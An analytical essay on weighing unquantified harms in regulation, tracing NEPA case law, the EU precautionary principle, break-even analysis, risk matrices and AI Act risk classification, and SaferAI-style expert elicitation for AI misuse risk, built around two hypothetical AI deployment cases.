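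*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to prepare a worst-case analysis even though the Council on Environmental Quality had repealed that requirement. Fogleman had predicted this kind of conflict because earlier decisions in at least two appeals courts seemed to require worst-case analysis regardless of the regulations. The Supreme Court held that NEPA itself had never required it and accepted the 1986 rule. It also held that NEPA prohibits only uninformed decisions, so an agency that has properly described a serious environmental harm may still decide that other benefits outweigh it, even if that decision is unwise.

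Courts could still rule against an agency that refused to consider a risk. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), a local group wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider a terrorist attack on a planned storage site for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. The agency replied that such an attack was too remote, that nobody could quantify its probability, that NEPA did not require worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place for security secrets. The appeals court held that these reasons did not justify a blanket refusal. An agency can study likely forms of attack, a plant's weak points and the possible release of radiation without a numerical probability, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was already doing so in its security work. The court also distinguished an unlikely event with grave consequences from a worst case,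 so the repeal of the worst-case requirement did not excuse the agency from studying such an event.

Another appeals court rejected this argument. It ruled that renewing the licence of the Oyster Creek nuclear plant in New Jersey would not count as the cause of an airstrike on the plant, because such an attack was too remote and speculative. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticises that ruling. The Californian group's victory was also limited. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote a supplementary assessment, which the group challenged as inadequate, but Judge Thomas rejected the challenge in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011).

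*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) narrowed the duty further. The case concerned a railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the agency that approved it did not have to study oil drilling at one end or refining at the other. According to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), agencies need not analyse the effects of projects that are separate in time or place from their own action, or outside their control. Courts must also give agencies "substantial" deference. An agency may therefore omit some foreseeable effects because they come from someone else's project.

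### The withdrawal of the rule

The four steps are no longer a binding, government-wide rule. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had directed the Council to issue regulations. The Council then withdrew all of its regulations through an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 11 April 2025, and made the withdrawal final in January 2026 in a rule of the same title (2026). It did so because it concluded that, without the 1977 order, it had no authority to bind other agencies. The Council expressly did not reconsider the content of its earlier rules, so the withdrawal is not evidence that disclosing missing information had failed.

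NEPA and Wright's interpretation of it remain in force, although judges must now defer more to agencies when applying it. The Act still requires at least a shorter assessment when the significance of a project's effects is unknown. It also requires agencies to develop methods for giving "presently unquantified" environmental values appropriate consideration. But each agency now sets its own procedures for handling missing information. The Council's updated guidance and template, published in September 2025, are non-binding, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*.

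### Precaution in European law

NEPA requires officials to investigate and disclose environmental effects, while the EU's precautionary principle allows them to act before the evidence is complete. Under the European Commission's 2000 *Communication on the precautionary principle*, officials should begin with a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and identify the uncertainty at each stage. If the evaluation reveals a possible danger but can't establish the risk with enough certainty, they may restrict the product or activity. The restriction should be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar cases, and based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should review it as the science develops and may assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

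The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (T-13/99), which an EU court decided in 2002. Farmers fed the antibiotic virginiamycin to animals to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use because bacteria in the animals might become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria that infect people, which would make related human medicines less effective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, argued that the ban was unlawful without a proper demonstration of risk.

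The court upheld the ban. It said authorities can't act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, one based on scientifically unverified conjecture, or demand zero risk, because no product could meet that standard. But they don't have to wait for conclusive proof or for people to fall ill. The available data must adequately support the risk, even if they don't fully establish that it exists or how large it is. Authorities may also depart from their scientific advisers if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

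This threshold is close to the American test for catastrophes, since both exclude conjecture and accept incomplete evidence. But when a possible catastrophe met the American test, the agency only had to write an analysis and could then approve the project, whereas an EU authority may ban a product once the threshold is met. The Communication also notes that some laws go further and forbid the sale of products such as medicines and pesticides until the manufacturer has shown that they are safe enough.

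### Applying the four steps to case B

The developer in case B would first have to ask whether it could obtain the missing information at a reasonable cost. Suppose a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with the model's help would take four months and cost $2 million. The Council counted delay as a cost, and it told agencies to judge costs in light of their programme's needs, without weighing them against the severity of the harm. A developer racing competitors could call four months exorbitant on that reading. This is a poor test for a possible epidemic, because the same trial might be wasteful if the harm were minor but worthwhile if it could kill thousands of people.

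If the developer didn't run the trial, its four steps might look like this:

| Step | What the developer would write |
|---|---|
| Disclose the gap | Nobody has tested whether novices with this model can complete the whole process of making a pathogen. Nobody has a credible probability for an attack. |
| Explain its relevance | If the model gets novices past the stages where they usually fail, more people could carry out an attack. This affects whether to publish the weights, which the developer can't recall, or to offer access that it can withdraw. |
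| Summarise the evidence | The model's scores on biology tasks; the RAND exercise, in which access to an earlier model made little difference; the views of biologists who think novices mainly lack practical skill, and of those who think a model can teach it. |
| Evaluate the effects | An account of where the model helps at each stage; published epidemic models for the spread of a known pathogen; a note of which conclusions rest on expert judgement alone. |

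An attack with a known pathogen would probably pass the test for catastrophes, because past outbreaks show what such a pathogen can do and the developer can measure at least part of the help its model gives. An attack with a pathogen unlike anything in nature would probably count as conjecture if the developer had no evidence that any model could design one. The developer could then leave that scenario out until an experiment suggested otherwise, and by then it might already have published the weights.

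### Where the comparison with AI holds

Wright's account of timing fits AI well. A developer that assesses a model only after training it has already spent the money and has a strong reason to release it. Publishing the weights then rules out every option that depends on controlling access. His reply to the "crystal ball" argument applies too. A company that gives investors forecasts of its revenue and of what its next models will do has little basis for calling a forecast of misuse guesswork. And a company that builds safeguards against biological misuse can't easily dismiss that misuse as too remote to assess, for the reason the court gave in the Diablo Canyon case.

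However, NEPA applies to federal agencies, and reaches private companies only when an agency funds, licenses or otherwise approves what they do. The breeder programme needed money from Congress every year, which gave a court a federal action to review. When a private developer needs no licence to release a model, the release involves no federal action, so even the 1978 rule would not have applied to it.

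AI systems also change faster than the breeder programme did. The Atomic Energy Commission planned that programme in 1968 on a schedule running to 1980, so an annual review could keep up with it. An AI developer may release several models in a year and change each of them after release. If an impact statement took two years to write and another two to defend in court, few people would still be using the system it described.

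The requirement for generally accepted methods causes more trouble. Engineers could use an established science to predict how oil would behave in a tidal bay, but AI testing has few generally accepted methods. If an assessor applied the 1986 wording strictly, much of the evidence about AI would not qualify, and the assessment would omit the harm because the science is young. The test in *Pfizer* is a better approach. The available data must adequately support the risk, but an authority can act while scientists still disagree. The test still requires a serious scientific assessment, so an AI regulator would need experts able to carry one out.

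In case B the harm also depends on what another person chooses to do. American courts disagreed about whether licensing a plant could count as a cause of a terrorist attack, and *Seven County* has since allowed agencies to ignore the effects of many separate projects. If an AI rule copied that limit, a developer could try to exclude misuse by arguing that the attacker acts later, elsewhere and outside the developer's control. The assessment would then omit the gravest risk in case B. The AI Act avoids this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

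Even a rule without these weaknesses would only require developers to follow a procedure. Under *Robertson*, an agency that had accurately described a grave harm was free to proceed. A developer under the same rule could likewise complete all four steps honestly and then publish the weights. Disclosure would still help, because outsiders could challenge the evidence, and a regulator with powers like those in *Pfizer* could use that evidence to justify a restriction. Without such a regulator, the decision would depend on how the developer weighed a harm it could not quantify.

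## How can harms without a number be weighed?

Even with an honest account of an unquantified harm, an official still has to compare it with benefits that usually have a number. In case A, the agency can work out how much staff time its system saves, but it has no agreed price for a false accusation. Break-even analysis avoids the need for a price. The analyst works out how large the harm would have to be to cancel the known benefits, and the official judges whether the real harm is larger or smaller.

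### Break-even analysis

Suppose the agency improves its system and retrains its caseworkers until it wrongly refuses only 4,000 people a year, and that the system saves $20 million a year in staff time. The break-even harm is the saving divided by the number of people:

$20,000,000 ÷ 4,000 = $5,000 per person

The system is worth running if a wrongful refusal does less than $5,000 of harm on average. Otherwise, the agency should change it or drop it. The saving must exclude benefits that the agency wrongly withheld, or the calculation would count the claimants' loss as a gain.

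The same division works when the severity has a number and the probability doesn't. Suppose that releasing the model in case B would bring benefits of $2 billion, and that an epidemic would cost $1 trillion:

$2 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2%

On this calculation, the release is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of an epidemic by less than 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. Sunstein concedes in *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* that cost-benefit analysis is "difficult or perhaps impossible" under Knightian uncertainty. Break-even analysis only sometimes avoids this problem. If every credible expert put the added probability below 1 in 100,000, their disagreement about the exact figure wouldn't matter. If their estimates ran from 0.01% to 1%, the calculation would show only that they disagree about whether the added probability is below the threshold. Whether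 a trillion-dollar loss should be treated as just a very large cost is a separate question.

American regulators have long had official guidance on this method in Circular A-4, the White House budget office's instructions for analysing proposed regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis when unquantified effects are likely to be important. A revision replaced that version in November 2023, but a White House order (2025) required the budget office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 text. The office did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, so the 2003 version applies. The circular covers the making of regulations, so the agency in case A would be using the method voluntarily.

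### Bounds, comparisons and conditions

A break-even figure is of little use to an official who can't tell whether the harm is above or below it. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014) suggests looking for upper or lower bounds, and for comparable cases in which someone has already assigned a value. One value he discusses is the $9 million that American regulators use for a "statistical life".

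Regulators derive that figure from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not by pricing anybody's life. If people will pay at most $90 to eliminate a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them would together pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Suppose that 1 in 2,000 wrongly refused claimants stops buying medicine and dies, which means two deaths a year among 4,000 people. At $9 million each, the deaths come to $18 million, or $4,500 per wrongful refusal. The debt, fear and humiliation of everyone else would then need to be worth only $500 a person to cancel the saving, and few officials would call that implausible. So a lower bound on one part of the harm can come close to deciding the case even if nobody has put a price on the humiliation.

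When neither bounds nor comparisons are available, Sunstein asks agencies to state what information is missing and under what conditions the benefits would justify the costs, which he calls "conditional justification". The agency might write that the system is justified if it wrongly refuses no more than 4,000 people a year and most of them receive back pay within a month. The agency can check both conditions later. Sunstein admits that in rare cases officials may have to "pick".

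His main example is a 2014 rule that required rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost between $546 million and $620 million, with quantifiable benefits of only $265 million to $396 million. On most reasonable assumptions, the costs exceeded those benefits by at least $200 million. The Department went ahead, pointing out that many of the victims would be very young children, that some would be hit by their own parents, that disabled and elderly people have unusual difficulty protecting themselves, and that a camera makes parking easier. These reasons aren't quantified, but a reader can see that together they must be worth at least $200 million to justify the rule, about as much as preventing 22 deaths at the standard value, and can dispute the Department's decision on that basis.

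Without such a figure, an official can use an unquantified effect to justify almost anything. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), the legal scholars Masur and Posner note that regulators sometimes report no monetary value for a rule's benefits, and sometimes report one but add that it is incomplete. The practice is still common. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* reports that 11 of the 30 major rules (36.7%) that the budget office reviewed in fiscal year 2023 did not quantify either costs or benefits. It quotes Masur and Posner's warning that this "may be leading to both under- and over-regulation". With AI, too, leaving harms unquantified can hide one that should have stopped a system, and it can let an opponent block a useful system by naming a harm without having to estimate its size.

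### What the break-even figure leaves to judgement

The final comparison is still a value judgement. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) accepts that the President and his appointees make that judgement in federal rulemaking, and considers only how analysts can help. In its example, a project has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in quantified costs, so even a modest unquantified cost could outweigh the $5 million margin.

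Analysts also make judgements, first about whom to count. The software in case A reads the medical files of every claimant, including those it never flags. With a million valid claims a year, the break-even value for the claimants' loss of privacy alone is $20 a person. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) cites a case in which an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to someone whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. The agency may be reading the files lawfully, so the €400 award can't be used to value the loss of privacy here. Still, it is much more plausible that a loss of privacy does over $20 of harm than that a wrongful refusal does over $5,000.

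The agency also cannot treat $20 and $5,000 as separate tests, because each figure assumes that the other harm is zero. If the loss of privacy is valued at $10 a person, it uses up half of the $20 million, and the break-even figure for wrongful refusals falls from $5,000 to $2,500. An agency that checks its unquantified harms one at a time may find each of them tolerable even when their total is not.

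Sunstein distinguishes three objections that people may have in mind when they call something like dignity unquantifiable. The first is that officials lack the facts. The second is that even when officials have the facts, the usual economic measure, how much people would pay, may be the wrong basis for policy. The third is that dignity and money are different kinds of good, so no sum is equivalent to a loss of dignity.

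Sunstein's example for the second complaint is a group of wheelchair users who would each pay $200 a year to use public bathrooms without help. He doubts that this settles what access is worth, since access could improve their lives far more than the same money would improve the lives of the people who pay for it. The complaint is especially strong in case A. People on benefits could pay very little to avoid a false accusation, however much it hurt them, so a survey of what they would pay would make the harm look small.

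On the third complaint, Sunstein accepts that human goods differ in kind but thinks nobody can avoid assigning some value to dignity. He is right that a decision implies such a value. An official who keeps the system running has in effect decided that sparing one more person a wrongful refusal is not worth $5,000 of staff time, even if she would never put it that way. But that doesn't mean she alone should choose the value, or that it should be the same in every decision.

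### Severity scales and risk matrices

Many assessors prefer to rank harms without giving them numerical values. An ordinal scale, such as "minor, serious, grave", shows that a grave harm is worse than a serious one, but not by how much. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, favour such scales for AI because precise severity scores are often arbitrary. They cite a finding that curators of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, often rate the same incident differently.

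That finding also counts against ordinal scales, because two curators who disagree about a score may disagree about whether a harm is serious or grave. Vei and colleagues partly address this problem by changing the severity ordering and adding errors to the ratings, and they report that their ranking of harm types stayed stable. Any assessor can run a similar check. If moving one disputed rating by a single step would reverse the decision, the official who signs the assessment should know that.

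Averaging ranks can mislead assessors because it treats every step on the scale as the same size. Suppose that rank 1 is a payment one day late, rank 2 a payment one month late, rank 3 the loss of a home and rank 4 a death. A payment one day late and a death have an average rank of 2.5, while two lost homes have an average of 3, so the pair that includes a death looks less serious. The Criticality Index, a cybersecurity measure that Vei and colleagues use as a benchmark, has this weakness because it relies on average ranks.

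A risk matrix has a similar fault. It is a grid with bands of probability on one axis and bands of severity on the other, and the cell a risk falls in determines its priority. Suppose the agency in case A scores probability as 1 (below 10%), 2 (10% to 50%) or 3 (above 50%), and severity as 1 (a loss below $1 million), 2 ($1 million to $10 million) or 3 (above $10 million). It then multiplies the two scores.

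| Risk | Probability | Loss | Matrix score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outage delays payments | 11% | $1.1 million | 2 × 2 = 4 | $121,000 |
| A data breach exposes medical files | 9% | $9 million | 1 × 2 = 2 | $810,000 |

The matrix gives the outage twice the score of the breach, although the breach has almost seven times the expected loss. This happens because the outage is just above the bottom of both its bands and the breach is just below the top of both its bands. The error is visible here because the table includes the underlying figures. Assessors mostly use a matrix when they don't have those figures, so they would not notice the error.

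A matrix can still separate the extremes, since no choice of bands would put a frequent, fatal error below a rare, trivial one. It is much less reliable in the middle of the grid, where most disputed risks fall. The same objection applies to Canada's points-based questionnaire.

### Three readings of "combination"

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but doesn't specify how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues set out three ways to read "combination".

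Under the expected-risk reading, risk is the sum of each harm's probability times its severity, so an extreme harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is low enough.

The balancing reading also takes benefits and costs into account. The assessor considers the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and regulators. The system then belongs in the lowest class of risk that leaves the balance acceptable. This reading explains why the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces but permits it for medical or safety reasons, since the purpose differs even though the intrusion may be the same.

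A severity-first assessor begins by asking how bad each harm would be, and estimates a probability only for harms above some threshold of severity. This saves effort where probabilities are hardest to find. It also gives different results from the expected-risk reading. Take two consequences of a wrongful refusal in case A, and suppose that a death scores 1,000 points for severity and a month's rent arrears scores 10:

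| Consequence | Severity | Probability per wrongful refusal | Expected risk | High risk if expected risk exceeds 3? | Examined further if severity exceeds 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| A month's rent arrears | 10 | 50% | 5 | Yes | No |

Balancing and severity-first assessment each miss harms that the other catches. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a mixture of the two. The Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in public because it interferes so severely with rights, whatever the probability of harm in a given case. Annex III likewise lists uses whose effects would be severe, but a provider can later argue that its own system poses no significant risk. This reading fits the structure of the Act, but it is their interpretation. They note that the EU has presented no specific method for calculating risk, either in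 the impact assessment for the original proposal or in the Commission's later guidelines.

Severity first suits unquantified harms better than a sum does, because assessors still consider a grave harm when they don't know its probability. But it can lead them to overlook mild harms that affect very many people, such as the loss of privacy in case A. Assessors who use it should therefore ask how many people a harm affects before they apply the threshold.

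### Risk hacking

Whoever chooses the reading can influence the result. Providers and deployers have an interest in a low classification, because more duties apply to high-risk systems. A provider may therefore adopt whichever interpretation suits it, so that the system ends up in too low a class, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". In the table above, a provider could keep deaths out of its assessment by using expected risk, or ignore rent arrears by starting with severity, and in either case truthfully say that it had combined probability and severity.

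The provider can also choose which event to assign a probability to. If a system wrongly refuses 4,000 of a million valid claims in a year, the probability of wrongful refusal is 0.4% per claim, but the probability of at least one wrongful refusal that year is practically 100%. Both figures are correct, and a provider that reports only the first makes the harm look rare.

A provider can also make a harm look unlikely by collecting little data. Gasiola and colleagues note that on a strictly frequentist view, which equates probability with observed frequency, a harm that nobody has observed has a probability of zero. Suppose the provider in case A tests 300 valid old claims and finds no wrongful flags. If it can then report the risk as zero, it benefits from stopping early. But a system that wrongly flags 1% of valid claims would pass that test about 5% of the time, and it would wrongly flag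 about 10,000 of every million valid claims.

Providers can also choose which end of a range to report. With the agency's range of 1% to 3%, that choice decides whether the system meets a 2% limit. A regulator that wanted to supervise more systems could choose the other end, and Gasiola and colleagues recognise that regulators have their own incentives.

None of this requires lying, so a duty of honesty won't prevent it. A regulator could prescribe one method, but Gasiola and colleagues doubt that any single interpretation of probability suits every case, and recommend that assessors give estimates under several. That makes risk hacking harder, because a provider would have to report both 0.4% per claim and 4,000 people a year, not just the figure that looks smaller. The regulator would still have to set a rule, before seeing the results, for which estimate should govern the decision.

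### Can anyone score a fundamental right?

Beyond the problems of price and probability, some legal scholars argue that measuring the value of a fundamental right is a contradiction in terms. Gasiola and colleagues list Yeung and Bygrave among those who question quantification, and cite them for the view that rights are moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. If a right is a boundary, a large enough benefit does not entitle anyone to cross it, and a score that lets the agency set $20 million against a claimant's dignity rests on a misunderstanding of what a right is. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it made the more limited claim that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least in money.

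Courts, however, already make judgements of degree. Malgieri and Santos, whom Gasiola and colleagues also list among the doubters, point to EU case law in which judges must measure how serious an interference is before deciding whether it is proportionate. Malgieri and Santos want assessors to consider how people perceive an interference as well as its objective features and actual effects. Several scholars, including Mantelero, have proposed ordinal scales for fundamental rights impact assessments. Each time a court decides that data protection outweighs the freedom to run a business in a particular case, it adds to an ordering that assessors can study.

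The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because ranking an interference, as courts do, is different from valuing a right. The objection becomes much stronger when an assessor adds up ranks across different rights or lets savings offset them, because the result then depends on the distances between ranks, which an ordinal scale doesn't define. Gasiola and colleagues themselves limit such trade-offs. They say that when a system affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose, although a very low probability of harm may still justify strict regulation instead of a ban.

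Even a careful ranking depends on who does it. Fry, drawing on the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, notes that any regulator that works by risk has to decide who is at risk and how much risk is tolerable. In Fry's example of European meat inspection, the risk is to public health, and inspectors can measure it by looking for bacteria such as salmonella. Fry argues that for some AI technologies, nobody can calculate either the probability or the impact of the harm. There is no comparable test for humiliation, and the agency's own staff are poorly placed to say how much of it a claimant should tolerate.

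### Keeping unquantified harms from counting as zero

An unquantified harm can be treated as worth nothing even if nobody decided that it was. An analyst adds up the effects that have numbers and puts the total in a summary, which is what the official reads. The simplest protection is to report each kind of information separately. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend stating how severe a consequence would be, how uncertain the estimate is, and how strong the knowledge behind it is. It is enough to rate the knowledge as "strong", "moderate" or "weak", and an assessment that rests on weak knowledge can still be honest.

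Researchers often don't report how uncertain their results are. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of fairness in AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability. Three-quarters of the time, the studies reported results with no estimate of how much they might vary. This matters because two tools with the same average can carry different risks. Under a common American test, a hiring process is unfair if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. In their example, two tools both average 85%, but one varies more, and its probability of falling below 80% is over 60% greater. Wilson and colleagues have proposed an "AI Risk Report Card" to report this uncertainty, although they say that researchers still need to test whether it helps.

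For case A, a summary on these lines might look like this:

| Effect | Who bears or receives it | Size | Strength of knowledge | Break-even value, if the other harm is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved staff time | The agency and taxpayers | $20 million a year | Moderate | Not applicable |
| Wrongful refusal | 4,000 claimants a year | No agreed price; deaths possible | Weak | $5,000 a person |
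| Loss of privacy | About a million claimants a year | No agreed unit | Weak | $20 a person |

There is no total at the bottom, so an official can't approve the system by reading one figure.

She should also explain in writing why she believes the average harm of a wrongful refusal is below $5,000, and name the evidence that would change her mind. "We considered the effect on dignity" is not a reason, because it would fit any decision. An official who refuses to deploy the system should meet the same standard, since Masur and Posner's warning applies to decisions for and against deployment. People can also compare written reasons over time. If the agency spends $8,000 to prevent one wrongful refusal in its housing programme but won't spend $5,000 in its disability programme, someone can ask it to explain the difference.

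The people affected should be able to challenge those reasons before the system goes into use. Vei and colleagues criticise existing AI risk frameworks for focusing on the provider's compliance and largely overlooking the people harmed. They cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters. The families lost money and also suffered unequal treatment, which a count of repayments would not show.

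In case A, the agency could show a panel of claimants the table and the draft reasons. Members could rank the harms, say whether $5,000 seems too high or too low, and add effects missing from the table, without having to put their own dollar value on humiliation. The agency would then have to answer them in writing. The panel would have its own biases. Members whose claims went smoothly may welcome faster decisions. People who gave up after a false accusation are unlikely to volunteer, so the agency would have to look for them through advice centres and doctors.

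## Can experts and models supply the missing probabilities?

The break-even probability in case B was 0.2%. There are no past attacks to count, so someone still has to judge whether the release would raise the probability of an attack by more or less than that.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. The bound is loose, though. Even if the true probability of a relevant attack were 14% a year, 20 years without one would happen about one time in twenty, so a 20-year record without attacks would do little to exclude probabilities below 14%. The actual record also comes from years when attackers had weaker AI or none.

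For a more precise figure, analysts can split the harm into stages and estimate each one, or they can ask experts for the total.

### Splitting an attack into stages

SaferAI, a research organisation, took the first approach in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of cyberattacks in which the attackers use AI. Ordinary cyberattacks are common, so the analysts had some data to start from, but attacks using AI more capable than today's have not happened yet. In the scenario they studied most closely, a ransomware group breaks into a small business, encrypts its data and threatens to publish a copy unless the business pays.

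They began by writing the risk as a product of four factors:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

AI could raise any of the four by bringing in new criminals, letting existing ones attack more often, making each attack more likely to work, or helping attackers do more damage.

Next, the analysts split the probability of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 objectives that attackers pursue, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines. They kept only the steps whose failure would stop the attack. Since the attacker must complete all of these, they multiplied the probabilities of completing each step, given that the attacker had completed the one before.

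They then estimated every factor for attackers without useful AI. Police forces, government agencies and security companies publish relevant figures, but the data are patchy. Attackers don't report their failures, and businesses often don't disclose successful attacks, to protect their reputations.

To account for AI, the analysts linked each factor to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither measures how well an AI system deceives employees, so for some steps the test result is only a weak proxy.

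No data connect a benchmark score to the success of a real attack, so the analysts asked 43 cybersecurity specialists for estimates, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI system that could solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and estimated again. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for one scenario.

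Finally, a computer combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. It picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplied the values and repeated the process many times. Each round used only one expert's ranges because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. The result was a spread of possible totals, which an analyst could use to say, for example, that if a model scores above a certain level, they are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion.

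### How ranges multiply

A smaller example shows what happens to uncertainty along the way. Suppose that one novice in case B makes a serious attempt at an attack while the model is available. Without the model, he would have almost no chance of making the pathogen, so nearly all of the risk is added by the release. The numbers are invented:

| Stage | Lowest | Best guess | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
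| He obtains the materials without being caught | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| He makes a working pathogen with the model's help | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| He releases it and it spreads | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| All three | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Each of the three ranges looks reasonable. The highest value is four or five times the lowest at each stage, but a hundred times the lowest for the whole attack. The best guess exactly equals the break-even probability. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is between $200 million and $20 billion, compared with $2 billion in benefits from release. Officials could therefore cite this table to support either approving the release or stopping it.

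The last row somewhat exaggerates the spread, because all three stages are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest values together. If the expert is 90% sure of each range and the errors at different stages are unrelated, a simulation would give a 90% range of about 0.05% to 0.8% for the total. That range is still roughly fifteenfold and includes the break-even probability. But the errors may be related. An expert who underestimates such novices' competence will give estimates that are too low at every stage, and the true figure could then be close to 2%.

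The table also assumes a single attempt. If the expert thought there could be one to five attempts, the top of the range would rise from 2% to almost 10%. Splitting a harm into more stages therefore doesn't make the overall estimate more precise unless people can estimate the stages much better than the whole.

### What the first models found

In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The estimates were higher still, and more uncertain, with a hypothetical system that could solve all the benchmark tasks. In the experts' distribution for the ransomware scenario, a minority of very high estimates raised the average, or "expected", damage above the range containing the middle half of the results.

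The human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. When they tried both methods on the ransomware scenario, the probabilities differed by 6% on average. But the language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human experts'. The human experts' estimate of the added risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

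The method can also produce effects that have nothing to do with AI. In two scenarios, the estimated damage fell when attackers had access to AI from late 2025. The simulated experts argued that unreliable tools might slow down skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than those used for attackers without AI, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI made these attacks less dangerous.

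Human experts made mistakes too. One gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the estimate for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had ignored the starting value. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and SaferAI has not yet tested the models against real incidents.

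Comparisons within a model may be more useful than its totals. Without AI, ransomware attackers were more likely to fail at gaining higher access rights than at moving between machines. With the AI of late 2025, the opposite was true. A company could use this comparison to decide which defences to strengthen first, even if it didn't believe the dollar estimate of damage.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) later applied SaferAI's approach to biological weapons as well as cyberattacks and proposed that regulators set limits on expected harm. Its estimates depend on both what a model can do and how the developer releases it, which matters in case B because publishing the weights and offering controlled access carry different risks. It calibrates the cyber model with data from public incidents and tests on simulated networks, but there are far fewer incidents to use for biological attacks.

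### Choices behind a test score

Even the benchmark scores in these models depend on choices. SaferAI represents an AI system by the hardest task it can solve, and assumes that it can solve all the easier ones. If a system solves only the first, second and fifth of five tasks, ranked from easiest to hardest, an analyst could place it at level two or level five, and the experts' estimates for those levels may differ widely.

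The ranking of tasks by difficulty is also uncertain. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the fastest human team took, so a tedious puzzle can rank above one that needs more skill. BountyBench lacked a reliable measure of difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings and asked an expert to check part of the result. The damage estimates also depend on the benchmark. They rose much more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench is harder and more realistic.

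Scores also go out of date quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and by late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. An assessor who reused a year-old risk estimate could greatly underestimate what an attacker can do.

### Is it better to ask for the total?

In the discussion of SaferAI's summary, one reader argued that cybersecurity experts would predict the damage better if analysts described the AI system and asked them for the total. Attacks may multiply once criminals find them profitable, and businesses may improve their defences as losses grow. An expert estimating the total can account for both effects, but SaferAI's models leave them out because they treat the factors as independent and the defences as fixed.

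SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a textbook on elicitation cites studies in favour of splitting an estimate into steps. Experts asked only for the total may also be imagining different attacks without realising it. The reader answered that experts who agree on every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. This disagreement doesn't show in a model that uses only the agreed steps, because the organisers chose how to combine them.

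Both objections are sound, and SaferAI hopes to use the two methods together. In case B, the developer could ask biologists for the overall probability before showing them the three stages. If they said 3% and their stage estimates multiplied to 0.2%, either they had made a mistake or the stages left out something they were worried about. It would be worth finding out which before averaging the two figures.

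### The MIT Delphi study

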